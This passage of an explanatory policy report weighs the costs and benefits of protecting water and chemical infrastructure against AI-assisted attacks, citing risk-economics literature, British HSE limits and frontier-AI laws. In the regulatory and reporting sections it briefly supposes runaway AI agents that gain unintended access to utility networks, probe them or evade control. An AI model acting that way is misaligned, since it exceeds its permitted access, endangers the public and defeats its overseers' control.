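In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that it makes sense to budget for an average, even though that average never occurs, because each decision belongs to a long series. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the highest expected value consistently across the series. This argument suits a national government, which faces hundreds of different hazards, better than a small town, which one disaster could bankrupt before its losses averaged out.

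### How likely a catastrophe must be for a measure to pay

The probability is the weakest number in these sums. Break-even analysis leaves it until last. The analyst starts with the cost of a measure and works out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (loss per catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose the invented country could pay $20 million a year for physical limits at its most dangerous sites, and that these would halve the chance of a catastrophe. With a loss of $10 billion, the break-even probability is 20 million / (10 billion × 0.5), which is 0.004, or 1 in 250 a year. Here is the same calculation for the two measures from the first section, with and without the trillion-dollar outcome:

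| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk removed | Break-even, $10 billion average loss | Break-even, $19.9 billion average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small protection programme | $1.5 million | Half | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Physical limits | $20 million | Half | 1 in 250 | 1 in 500 |
| Restriction on AI models | $500 million | All | 1 in 20 | 1 in 40 |

The small programme is worth its cost even if the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000, the tree's figure without AI, so an official can approve it without any opinion on what AI adds. The restriction isn't worth its cost even at 1 in 133. Only the decision on physical limits depends on the dispute about how much AI adds, and it also depends on how costly the worst catastrophes are. With the allowance for a faulty model, the yearly chance without AI was about 1 in 336. That is too low to justify the limits if every catastrophe costs $10 billion,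 but high enough if one in a hundred costs $1 trillion.

The method can also estimate the value of learning the true probability. If officials think 0.0005 and 0.0075 are equally likely, the average is 0.004, which is exactly the break-even point, so they have no reason to prefer either adopting or rejecting the physical limits. Either choice has an even chance of being wrong, and a wrong choice costs $17.5 million a year. Learning the answer would therefore be worth up to $8.75 million a year. This is a better argument for testing models and collecting incident reports than any frightening scenario.

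### Counterterrorism spending and the break-even test

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, developed their version of the method because American agencies rarely asked how likely an attack was or how much a measure would reduce the risk. By their count, yearly spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed, generously, that the increase removed half the risk. They then calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any security measures at all, for the increase to pay:

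- 300 like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, at $500 million each
- 30 like the London bombings of 2005, at $5 billion each
- three like those of 11 September every four years, at $200 billion each

In the twelve years after 2001, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in which people planned or carried out such violence, many with no realistic prospect of causing $500 million in damage. They concluded that the increase in US counterterrorism spending had probably been too large.

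In Mueller and Stewart's analysis, hardened cockpit doors looked cost-effective. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would be worth its cost if it prevented 90 percent of the damage from one attack like those of 11 September every 60 years. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's effort and seemed to add almost no security. Mueller and Stewart also cite a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, getting people to report suspicious packages, reduced risk by 60 percent, while expensive bag searches reduced it by only 15 percent. The equivalent at a waterworks would be to replace default passwords before buying security products.

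People who defend the spending say that the public never hears about the worst plots. Mueller and Stewart doubt this, since police usually publicise their successes, and a Washington Post reporter who asked agencies for examples got none. Another defence is that security deters attackers, who then never appear in any count. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist can easily find another target, which is close to Cox's point about attackers who choose the weaker plant. The same objection applies to protection at waterworks. If attackers switch targets and the physical limits remove only a quarter of the national risk, the break-even probability doubles to 1 in 125, and the limits are no longer worth their cost at a probability of 1 in 133.

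A harder problem for their case is that, as they note, the attacks of 2001 killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history. An analyst who did the same sums in August 2001, using the record up to then, might well have rejected the cockpit doors. Break-even analysis makes the judgement about probability easier to see, but it doesn't remove the need for somebody to make that judgement.

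An airport body scanner is useful only against somebody carrying a weapon, but a water system's pump that is too small to poison anyone also protects against a careless operator. This strengthens the case for spending on physical limits. If they prevent $12 million a year of ordinary damage, the protection against catastrophe effectively costs the country $8 million, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 625.

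### When the worst cases dominate the calculation

These calculations all assume that the average loss is finite and that analysts can roughly estimate it. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this assumption is false for some dangers.

His argument starts from the limits of past cases, which show fairly well what usually happens but very little about extremes. Suppose the size of a disaster follows a bell curve, on which huge disasters are so rare that they barely affect the average. If nobody knows how wide the curve is, a careful forecaster has to average over many possible widths, including some very wide ones. The result is a Student-t curve, which has a fat tail, meaning that the probability shrinks slowly as the disaster gets bigger.

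In Weitzman's model, the harm to people's welfare grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, faster than the probability shrinks. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm with no upper limit, a result he named the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up nearly everything to avoid the danger. He knew nobody would, and he made the answer finite by setting a floor on consumption, at a level so low that people die. But the answer then depends on the floor. If society values survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of present consumption, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1 percent. Economists have no good way to choose between these values when civilisation is at stake.

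Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, which implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely the impact. It also requires both a fat tail and extreme aversion to risk. When Nordhaus measured economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that the theorem would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe. He added that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcome, that outcome is no reason to prefer one policy to another.

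Nordhaus also suggested a practical test, using a rule about how close to a fault line people may build. Suppose planners who consider only earthquakes that come at least once a century settle on 100 metres. They then repeat the calculation, including earthquakes ten times rarer, and then ten times rarer again. If the answer stays near 100 metres, the tail doesn't matter. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy, and the dismal theorem applies. He thought nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" of this kind in climate change, though he called the theorem a useful reminder to look.

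Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these criticisms. Analysts can easily remove the infinity, he wrote, but the resulting number still depends on obscure choices about the tail. He compared the reader to a homeowner whose two equally credible advisers disagree about whether fire insurance is necessary. Tossing a coin to decide would be foolish, because being uninsured in a fire is much worse than buying insurance that turns out to be unnecessary.

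Both economists agree that tails are thin when exposure is limited. Weitzman accepted that this is true of the overwhelming majority of real cost-benefit analyses, because only a limited part of what society owns is exposed. Exposure is also limited here, since a waterworks can harm only the people who drink its water and a gas cloud can harm only those who live within its reach. If 20,000 people live near a chemical plant, their deaths could count for at most $140 billion, at $7 million each.

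Limits of this kind make the average finite, but it may still depend on where the limit lies. Suppose every catastrophe costs at least $1 billion, and each doubling of the loss makes it less likely by a fixed proportion. The average loss then depends on that proportion and on the largest loss that is physically possible:

| A loss at least twice as large is | Limit of $100 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | Limit of $10 trillion |
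|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter as likely | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| half as likely | $5.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 71 percent as likely | $19 billion | $62 billion | $199 billion |

The worst case hardly affects the average in the top row but accounts for most of it in the bottom row. There, an engineer who lowered the limit from $1 trillion to $100 billion would reduce the expected loss by more than two-thirds without changing the probability. With no limit, the averages in the lower two rows would be infinite. Nobody knows which row describes water and chemical systems, but people can count the stock of chemicals and the number of neighbours.

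The dismal theorem doesn't apply to a single plant, but it comes closer to applying if one flaw could disable utilities across a whole country for months. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his short list of possible catastrophes, alongside pandemics and asteroids. The harm from an AI system that could disable infrastructure everywhere might have no obvious limit. But protecting waterworks would then be only a small part of the remedy, because most of the loss would occur elsewhere.

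### The objection from fanaticism

Philosophers have worried about a more extreme version of the same problem. In Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fabulous reward tomorrow. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minuscule chance of it has a higher expected value than the wallet. Someone who always maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that even a tiny chance of a big enough prize can be better than any certain good.

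Critics of AI safety similarly complain that someone who is free to imagine any number of deaths can justify any expense at any probability, so imaginary problems will always take priority over real ones.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each new ticket looks better than the last. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

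Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, recommending that someone give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. It can be timid, sometimes allowing someone to refuse an arbitrarily large improvement because of a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra years of life add almost nothing. They find a matching floor for bad things hard to believe, since extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts the reckless option, which it calls fanaticism, arguing that the alternatives have even worse consequences.

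People can debate the risks to water systems without first resolving Pascal's mugging. The mugger's argument works only because he can raise the stakes without limit, whereas a disaster at a chemical plant can't kill more people than it can reach. The objection therefore applies to arguments that justify spending on waterworks by a remote chance of human extinction, but not to those that use a bounded loss.

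### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to refuse the mugger is to treat his promise as impossible. Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should round very small probabilities down to zero, whatever is at stake. Philosophers call this policy Nicolausian discounting, after the 18th-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Without it, he argued, someone who maximises expected utility will in some situations needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death.

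A policy of ignoring small probabilities needs a threshold, and the proposals in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* differ enormously. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet, also writing in the 18th century, chose 1 in 144,768. Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion and regards the choice as partly subjective.

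A yearly chance of one in a few hundred is far above all of these. Even the tree's figure without AI, 1 in 2,000, is five times Buffon's threshold. Over 30 years, a yearly chance of 0.0075 adds up to about 20 percent. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly contrasts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 100, which nobody would round to zero, with the chances in the philosophers' puzzles, which are more like 1 in 10²⁰.

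But the same danger can fall below a threshold if someone describes it in smaller pieces. A yearly chance of 1 in 133 is 1 in 49,000 on any given day, which Buffon would ignore. Divided among 152,000 water systems, it is about 1 in 20 million a year for each. If every manager rounded that to zero, nobody would protect anything, and the national risk would remain 1 in 133. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) raises this dependence on description, among other difficulties, for theories that exclude unlikely possibilities. Another is that a manager who ignores everything below 1 in 10,000 treats a 1 in 11,000 chance of a gas leak the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, so he won't pay even a dollar to reduce the first to the second.

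In some choices every outcome is improbable. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance, yet one of them will win. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that people who discount small probabilities need a rule for telling such cases apart from the mugger's, and that an acceptable rule is hard to find. Pruss (2022) proposed a gentler method, which keeps the unlikely outcomes but trims their values, so that outcomes beyond a cut-off count as if they were exactly at the cut-off.

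The choice between these rules can change a practical calculation. In the invented country, the trillion-dollar catastrophe has a yearly chance of 1 in 13,333, which Condorcet would take into account but Buffon would ignore. Trimming at Buffon's threshold would mean counting it as a $10 billion catastrophe, which would lower the expected loss from $149 million back to $75 million. Such a rule could therefore determine whether the extreme tail counts, but it gives no reason to dismiss the ordinary $10 billion catastrophe.

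Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, noted that it is hard to rule out mainstream projects to protect the distant future without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. Safer chemical plants seem to belong on the same list. He also warned against the opposite mistake of claiming that projects to protect the distant future deserve priority even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

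### Probability neglect and the risks of precaution

Most people judge a danger by picturing it, not by comparing its probability with Buffon's threshold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a danger arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and think little about how likely it is. In one experiment, he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some read that the risk was 1 in a million, others 1 in 100,000. The two groups' offers differed by much less than tenfold, and a gruesome description of the disease raised offers.

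Officials can make the same mistake even when they calculate the risk. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse them of focusing on worst cases, adding probabilities that they should multiply, and looking at relative instead of absolute risk. In the event tree, an attempt made with AI has to pass four steps, with chances of 5, 10, 5 and 10 percent. Adding those chances gives an alarming 30 percent, but because the attempt must pass every step, they should be multiplied, which gives 1 in 40,000. The tree also has AI making a catastrophe 15 times as likely, a relative figure that sounds just as alarming however small the original chance was.

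Neglecting probability can also lead people to dismiss a risk. Someone who can't picture a disaster at the local waterworks may treat its probability as zero, which is no more careful than treating it as certain.

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) criticized the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. He objected that the principle forbids too much, because precautions also carry risks. For example, after the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, partly from fear and partly to avoid the extra screening. Mueller and Stewart estimated that this led to 2,300 more deaths by the end of 2003, which would be more than three-quarters of the number killed in the attacks.

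Some writers blamed Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic on officials who had cut back chlorination because they feared its by-products cause cancer. Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant argued in 2005 that poor pipes and weak public health services were a better explanation. Whoever is right about Peru, chlorination involves a trade-off, since it does create by-products and people died in Walkerton for lack of it.

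Precautions against AI would involve similar trade-offs. Cutting off all remote access to a plant would close one route to intruders, but it would also prevent an engineer from fixing a failing pump remotely at night. Banning AI from control rooms would prevent some bad doses, but it would also remove software that might notice a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield. A complicated login can keep out the crew during an emergency.

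In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defended a limited form of precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also count what the precautions cost. His argument applies better to runaway agents than to hackers, because the record of runaway agents is still too short to support an estimate. His condition about cost would still rule out an expensive restriction adopted to protect waterworks alone.

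### Ordinary failures that compete for the same money

A measure can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong purchase, because the money might do more good elsewhere. Suppose $20 million spent replacing old pipes in the invented country would prevent $30 million of damage a year. The physical limits would have to prevent at least as much to be the better purchase, which raises the yearly chance needed to justify them from 1 in 250 to 1 in 167. At 1 in 133, they are still the better purchase, but by a small margin.

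Real utilities have many such uses for money. Researchers at Utah State University estimated in 2023 that about 260,000 water mains break each year in the United States and Canada, and that repairs cost $2.6 billion. The EPA estimated the same year that American drinking-water systems need $625 billion of investment over two decades, or about $31 billion a year. The $70 million that AI adds to the expected loss in the invented country would be about 0.2 percent of that annual amount.

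Weather has done far more damage than hackers. In August 2022, flooding and years of neglect at the main treatment plant left about 150,000 people in Jackson, Mississippi, without safe running water. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, residents of Asheville, North Carolina, went 53 days without drinkable tap water. The attack on Braham stopped its plant for a couple of hours. Operator error and neglect also did more harm at Walkerton and Bhopal than any hacker has done to a water or chemical system.

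This is the sceptics' best practical argument. It is strong against any large programme aimed only at AI, but weaker against cheap measures. Even without AI, the small programme in the invented country returns at least $2.5 million a year for its $1.5 million, slightly more per dollar than the pipes. The choice is also less stark when one purchase serves both purposes, as practice in manual operation does. And a legislature that refuses money for security won't necessarily spend it on pipes.

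In a small town, the operator's time may be scarcer than money, and an afternoon spent on a security questionnaire takes him away from checking the chlorine.

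## Comparing the risk with official limits and choosing measures

Regulators and emergency planners can't do a full cost-benefit calculation for every rare disaster at every site. Some set a tolerability limit, a frequency above which they treat a given number of deaths as unacceptable. Others choose a bad but plausible scenario and prepare for it. Lawmakers and AI companies have recently added thresholds that determine when an AI developer has to act.

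### The British limit for 50 deaths at one site

The limit most relevant to this dispute comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE had in mind sites such as a large chemical works beside a housing estate.

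The British limit came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived near a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The limit is therefore a political judgment about one place. The Netherlands long used a different guideline, which became stricter with the square of the number of deaths. For 50 deaths, it allowed a risk of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times as strict as the British limit.

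Nobody could derive HSE's limit from cost-benefit analysis, which HSE argues sets no upper bound on risk by itself. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so an accident that killed 50 people counted as a £50 million loss. At a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, the expected loss was £10,000 a year, and almost any chemical works earns more than that. HSE still treats a risk above the limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons.

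A site below the limit still has duties. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances, applies this duty in three bands:

- If the risk is intolerable, the company must reduce it almost irrespective of cost.
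- If the risk is tolerable, the company must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable at that particular site.
- If the risk is very low, the company can usually rely on current good practice. For one person, that means a yearly chance of death below about one in a million.

HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that any judgment about disproportionate cost should take into account the possibility of many people dying at once.

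This duty can require a measure that fails the break-even test, such as the invented country's physical limits, which cost $20 million a year. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 336, the limits avert about $15 million of expected harm a year. They cost a third more than that, which is hardly gross disproportion, so the owners would probably have to install them. At 1 in 2,000, the cost is eight times the benefit, and the owners could reasonably argue against them. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s it suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

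HSE also doesn't consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. When it assesses a safety investment on the railways, for example, it leaves the government to decide whether the health service needs the money more. This makes HSE's job manageable, but someone still has to decide whether to spend money on a smaller dosing pump or on new pipes.

### Applying the limit to the invented country

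The event tree gave a yearly chance of 0.0075, or 1 in 133, that an attack would kill at least 50 people once AI was helping the attackers. HSE's limit is 0.0002. The national figure is about 38 times the limit, but the limit applies to one site, so the comparison depends on how many sites share the risk. Suppose the country has 152,000 water systems, like the United States:

| Sites that share the risk equally | Yearly chance at each site | Compared with HSE's limit |
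|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 133 | 38 times as high |
| 30 | 1 in 4,000 | 1.25 times as high |
| 500 | 1 in 67,000 | 13 times lower |
| 152,000 | 1 in 20 million | about 4,000 times lower |

The last row gives a risk of about 5 in 100 million per site, but it includes thousands of systems too small to kill 50 people. The row with 500 sites is more realistic, and its risk per site is also well below the limit. The risk per site would exceed the limit only if all the risk were concentrated in fewer than 38 sites.

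These figures cover only attacks, but HSE's limit applies to the total risk of such an accident at a site. If corrosion at a plant already creates a 1 in 6,000 yearly chance of a deadly gas leak, attacks can add only about 1 in 30,000 before the plant reaches the limit.

Even if every site meets the limit, the country may not be safe. If 500 sites were all exactly at the limit, the country could expect a catastrophe about once every ten years.

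### Attacks on many sites at once

A limit for each site works even less well when one attack can hit many sites. In the invented country, the flaw in the shared controller shuts down all 400 small waterworks for five days once in a thousand years on average. Suppose 100 people die in such a shutdown, most of them hospital patients, which is one death for every four towns. No single waterworks could cause 50 deaths this way, so an inspector who checked them one at a time would find none above the limit. But for the country as a whole, the yearly chance of those 100 deaths is 1 in 1,000, five times HSE's limit.

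HSE's definition of a site suggests a partial solution. It treats a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as a single activity. A regulator could likewise assess all the waterworks that use the same controller or contractor together. HSE also says that responsibility usually falls on whoever creates a risk or can do something about it. That could include a controller's manufacturer, which can redesign the controller when a town council can't.

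The 1 in 5,000 figure might not suit such a case. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam, and describes it as a guideline to be used with common sense. It adds that people may tolerate different levels of risk in peace and war, and the American water attacks of 2026 came during a war. The larger difficulty is estimating the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Engineers have records of how often valves and tanks fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

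### Planning for a reasonable worst case

HSE accepts that when uncertainty is great, decisions may have to depend more on consequences than on likelihood. British emergency planners do this with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a public version of an internal security assessment, uses this method. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, and of attacks over two. They score impact from 1 to 5 by the worst effect in any of seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy.

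The 2026 edition raises the impact rating of a water infrastructure failure to 5 (catastrophic) because new analysis found much larger effects on essential services than planners had expected. Its chart puts this risk in the same box as a new pandemic, with a 5 to 25 percent chance in five years. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, from an earlier edition, describes a regional failure that could leave tap water unsafe even after boiling. Water companies would have to provide another supply within 24 hours. The 2026 guide warns that an outage affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasting for weeks, could overwhelm the usual response, and that the authorities might then consider evacuation.

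A separate entry, new in 2026, covers a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Malicious software leaves a water company unable to monitor or control its systems, and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact, a level that includes up to 200 deaths. That likelihood covers two years, so the annual figure is roughly 2.5 to 13 percent, several times the invented country's 0.75 percent. But the two figures can't be compared directly. The impact score depends on the worst of the seven effects, so planners may have called the attack moderate because of lost services rather than because they expected 50 deaths.

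The Cabinet Office's *Accidental large toxic chemical release from an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site*, also from an earlier edition, describes a large gas release near a town. It covers only accidents, not attacks on the plant's controls. Neither the water scenario nor the chemical one names AI as the cause. The government treats AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk and assesses it separately, but officials responsible for each emergency must show how AI could make it worse. According to the guide, AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to attempt.

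The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. The register suits decisions about measures such as water tankers and hospital reserves, which help whether a burst main, a hacker or a runaway AI agent has cut the supply. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on the rarest disasters, because planners exclude highly unlikely extremes from the start. The hypothetical trillion-dollar catastrophe, with a yearly chance of 1 in 13,333, would therefore probably not appear in it.

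### How AI rules define catastrophe and what they require

American AI laws use casualty numbers similar to HSE's, but for a different purpose. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by whether an AI model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI cover similar developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability.

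| Rule | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths | Assess the risk, reduce it, and hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable |
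| OpenAI's Critical cyber level, April 2025 version | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Put safeguards in place during development, not only before release |

None of these rules sets a maximum probability, so nobody can check the invented 0.0075 against them. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Under the EU code, each company defines which risks it will accept and justifies its choice.

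SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that developers must publish transparency reports and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and that whistleblowers are protected. According to BillTrack50, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these requirements prevents a developer from releasing a model that is good at attacking waterworks.

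The casualty threshold is only part of California's definition, which also requires the harm to involve help with a weapon, a model that commits a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or a model that evades control. A runaway agent that shut down a city's filters could qualify. An intruder who directed a model step by step, as in Monterrey, might not, even though that kind of misuse has the best field evidence. A plant's own model that chose a bad chlorine dose probably wouldn't qualify either.

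New York's 2025 bill similarly counted harm caused by another person only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers a narrower standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European code comes closest to covering water systems, because its list of systemic risks includes large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a model contributes to serious and irreversible disruption of such infrastructure, the developer must make a first report within two days of learning of it, compared with ten days for a death. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

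OpenAI's Critical level is defined by what a model can do, so testers can apply it before anyone gets hurt and without estimating a probability. But it is a poor guide to the danger for small utilities, because it concerns attacks on well-defended systems, and a model far below it could break into a waterworks that still uses its default password. The level is more relevant to large chemical plants with good security. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is a much higher threshold than California's. Milwaukee's outbreak would probably fall below it.

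### Measures for each level of attention

If the risk only warrants monitoring, the main measure is incident reporting. A 2022 American law known as CIRCIA will require water utilities and other operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once the final rules take effect. Mondaq expected the rules in September 2026. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* points out that the law sets no minimum standard of security. Two of the eight recommendations in Nicole Tisdale's testimony to a House subcommittee (Tisdale, 2026) are to use the reports to guide research on water security and to produce a yearly intelligence assessment of threats to water.

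Reporting of AI incidents still has a large gap. Utilities will report to CISA, while AI developers report to California, whose definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death or injury. If an AI agent gained unintended access to a waterworks' systems and a crew stopped it before it did harm, the developer might not have to report it, and the utility might not know an AI was involved.

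The next level of attention is protecting the plants. Federal agencies advise utilities to take controllers off the public internet, route remote access through a secure gateway, keep a clean copy of each controller's program and practise manual operation. On 28 July 2026, CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain and Canada published more detailed advice on isolating vital systems so that they keep working after a break-in, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*.

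Most of this advice is voluntary. In March 2023 the EPA issued a memorandum telling states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged it in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October. In 2024 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the EPA relied on water systems to agree to improvements. It recommended that the agency assess whether it needed more authority.

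The EPA can still require systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and maintain emergency plans, and it can act in an emergency. Congressional Research Service (2026) counts at least 100 enforcement actions under the risk-assessment law between 2020 and 2024. The often-quoted finding that over 70 percent of inspected systems were in violation also concerns that law, so it shows that many utilities hadn't properly completed their assessments and plans, but not whether a hacker could get in. The EPA inspector general's 2024 review is a better source on that question. It found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of the 1,062 systems it reviewed, each of which serves 50,000 people or more.

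A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered security standards for water systems and provide $600 million a year, according to CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). Split equally among 152,000 systems, the money would come to about $3,900 each a year. Split among only the roughly 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems that serve most Americans, it would come to about $121,000 each. Concentrating the money on these larger systems makes more sense for preventing a catastrophe at a single site. Spreading it across all systems does more about a weakness shared by hundreds of small towns, although $3,900 would pay for little of an engineer's time.

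In the article, Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky favour stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Tisdale proposes travelling cybersecurity experts for rural systems, so that many towns could share one expert's salary. The Texas pilot of Project Watershed 250 is free for utilities, but Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky think it does not address the underlying causes. For comparison, ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the British government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, though neither sum is only for water.

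The strongest response is to restrict AI models. SB 53 doesn't do this, while the EU code and OpenAI's policy can delay a release or limit access. The cost is hard to estimate because it includes useful work that people would otherwise have done with the models. As the example of a hypothetical restriction costing $500 million a year showed, water and chemical risks are unlikely to justify a broad restriction by themselves. They could justify narrower measures, such as testing whether a model can disrupt an industrial process, or checking the identity of customers who want its full hacking abilities.

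### The objection that AI adds nothing

A sceptic can accept all the cheap protections and still reject the case for worrying about AI. Utilities should change default passwords and practise manual operation because people already attack utilities, so the AI scenario doesn't change what a sensible manager would do.

There is good support for this. Experts told Axios that AI isn't fundamentally changing how hackers break in (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise blamed the expected rise in incidents on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, not on new methods of attack. The centre still recommends basic measures, such as updates, backups and limits on administrator access. In the invented country, the small protection programme was worth its cost even if AI added nothing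 to the risk.

AI does affect how quickly utilities need to act. According to Sabin, attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could target it, and AI now saves them much of that work. A town can no longer count on its old equipment being too obscure to be worth attacking. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that Horne expects AI attacks on British infrastructure by 2028. American water policy moves more slowly, and more than three years after the EPA's memorandum, no general federal cybersecurity standard for water systems has replaced it.

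In the invented country, postponing the $1.5 million-a-year programme for five years saves $7.5 million but adds $12.5 million to the expected loss without AI, or $187.5 million with it. The delay therefore leaves the country $5 million worse off without AI and $180 million worse off with it. The programme is worth buying in both cases, but waiting is 36 times as costly with AI.

The sceptic can answer that a rise in ordinary attacks would also be a reason to hurry, even if none of them could kill anyone. That is probably right for securing passwords and exposed controllers. The argument is less convincing for adding physical limits at chemical plants, where most of the benefit comes from preventing a rare disaster.

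The objection fails for duties on AI developers, because a utility can't perform those duties itself. A waterworks with perfect passwords may still be unable to tell that an AI company's agent has been probing its network, but the developer has a record of what the agent did. Australia learned about the Medicare breach only when OpenAI reported it.
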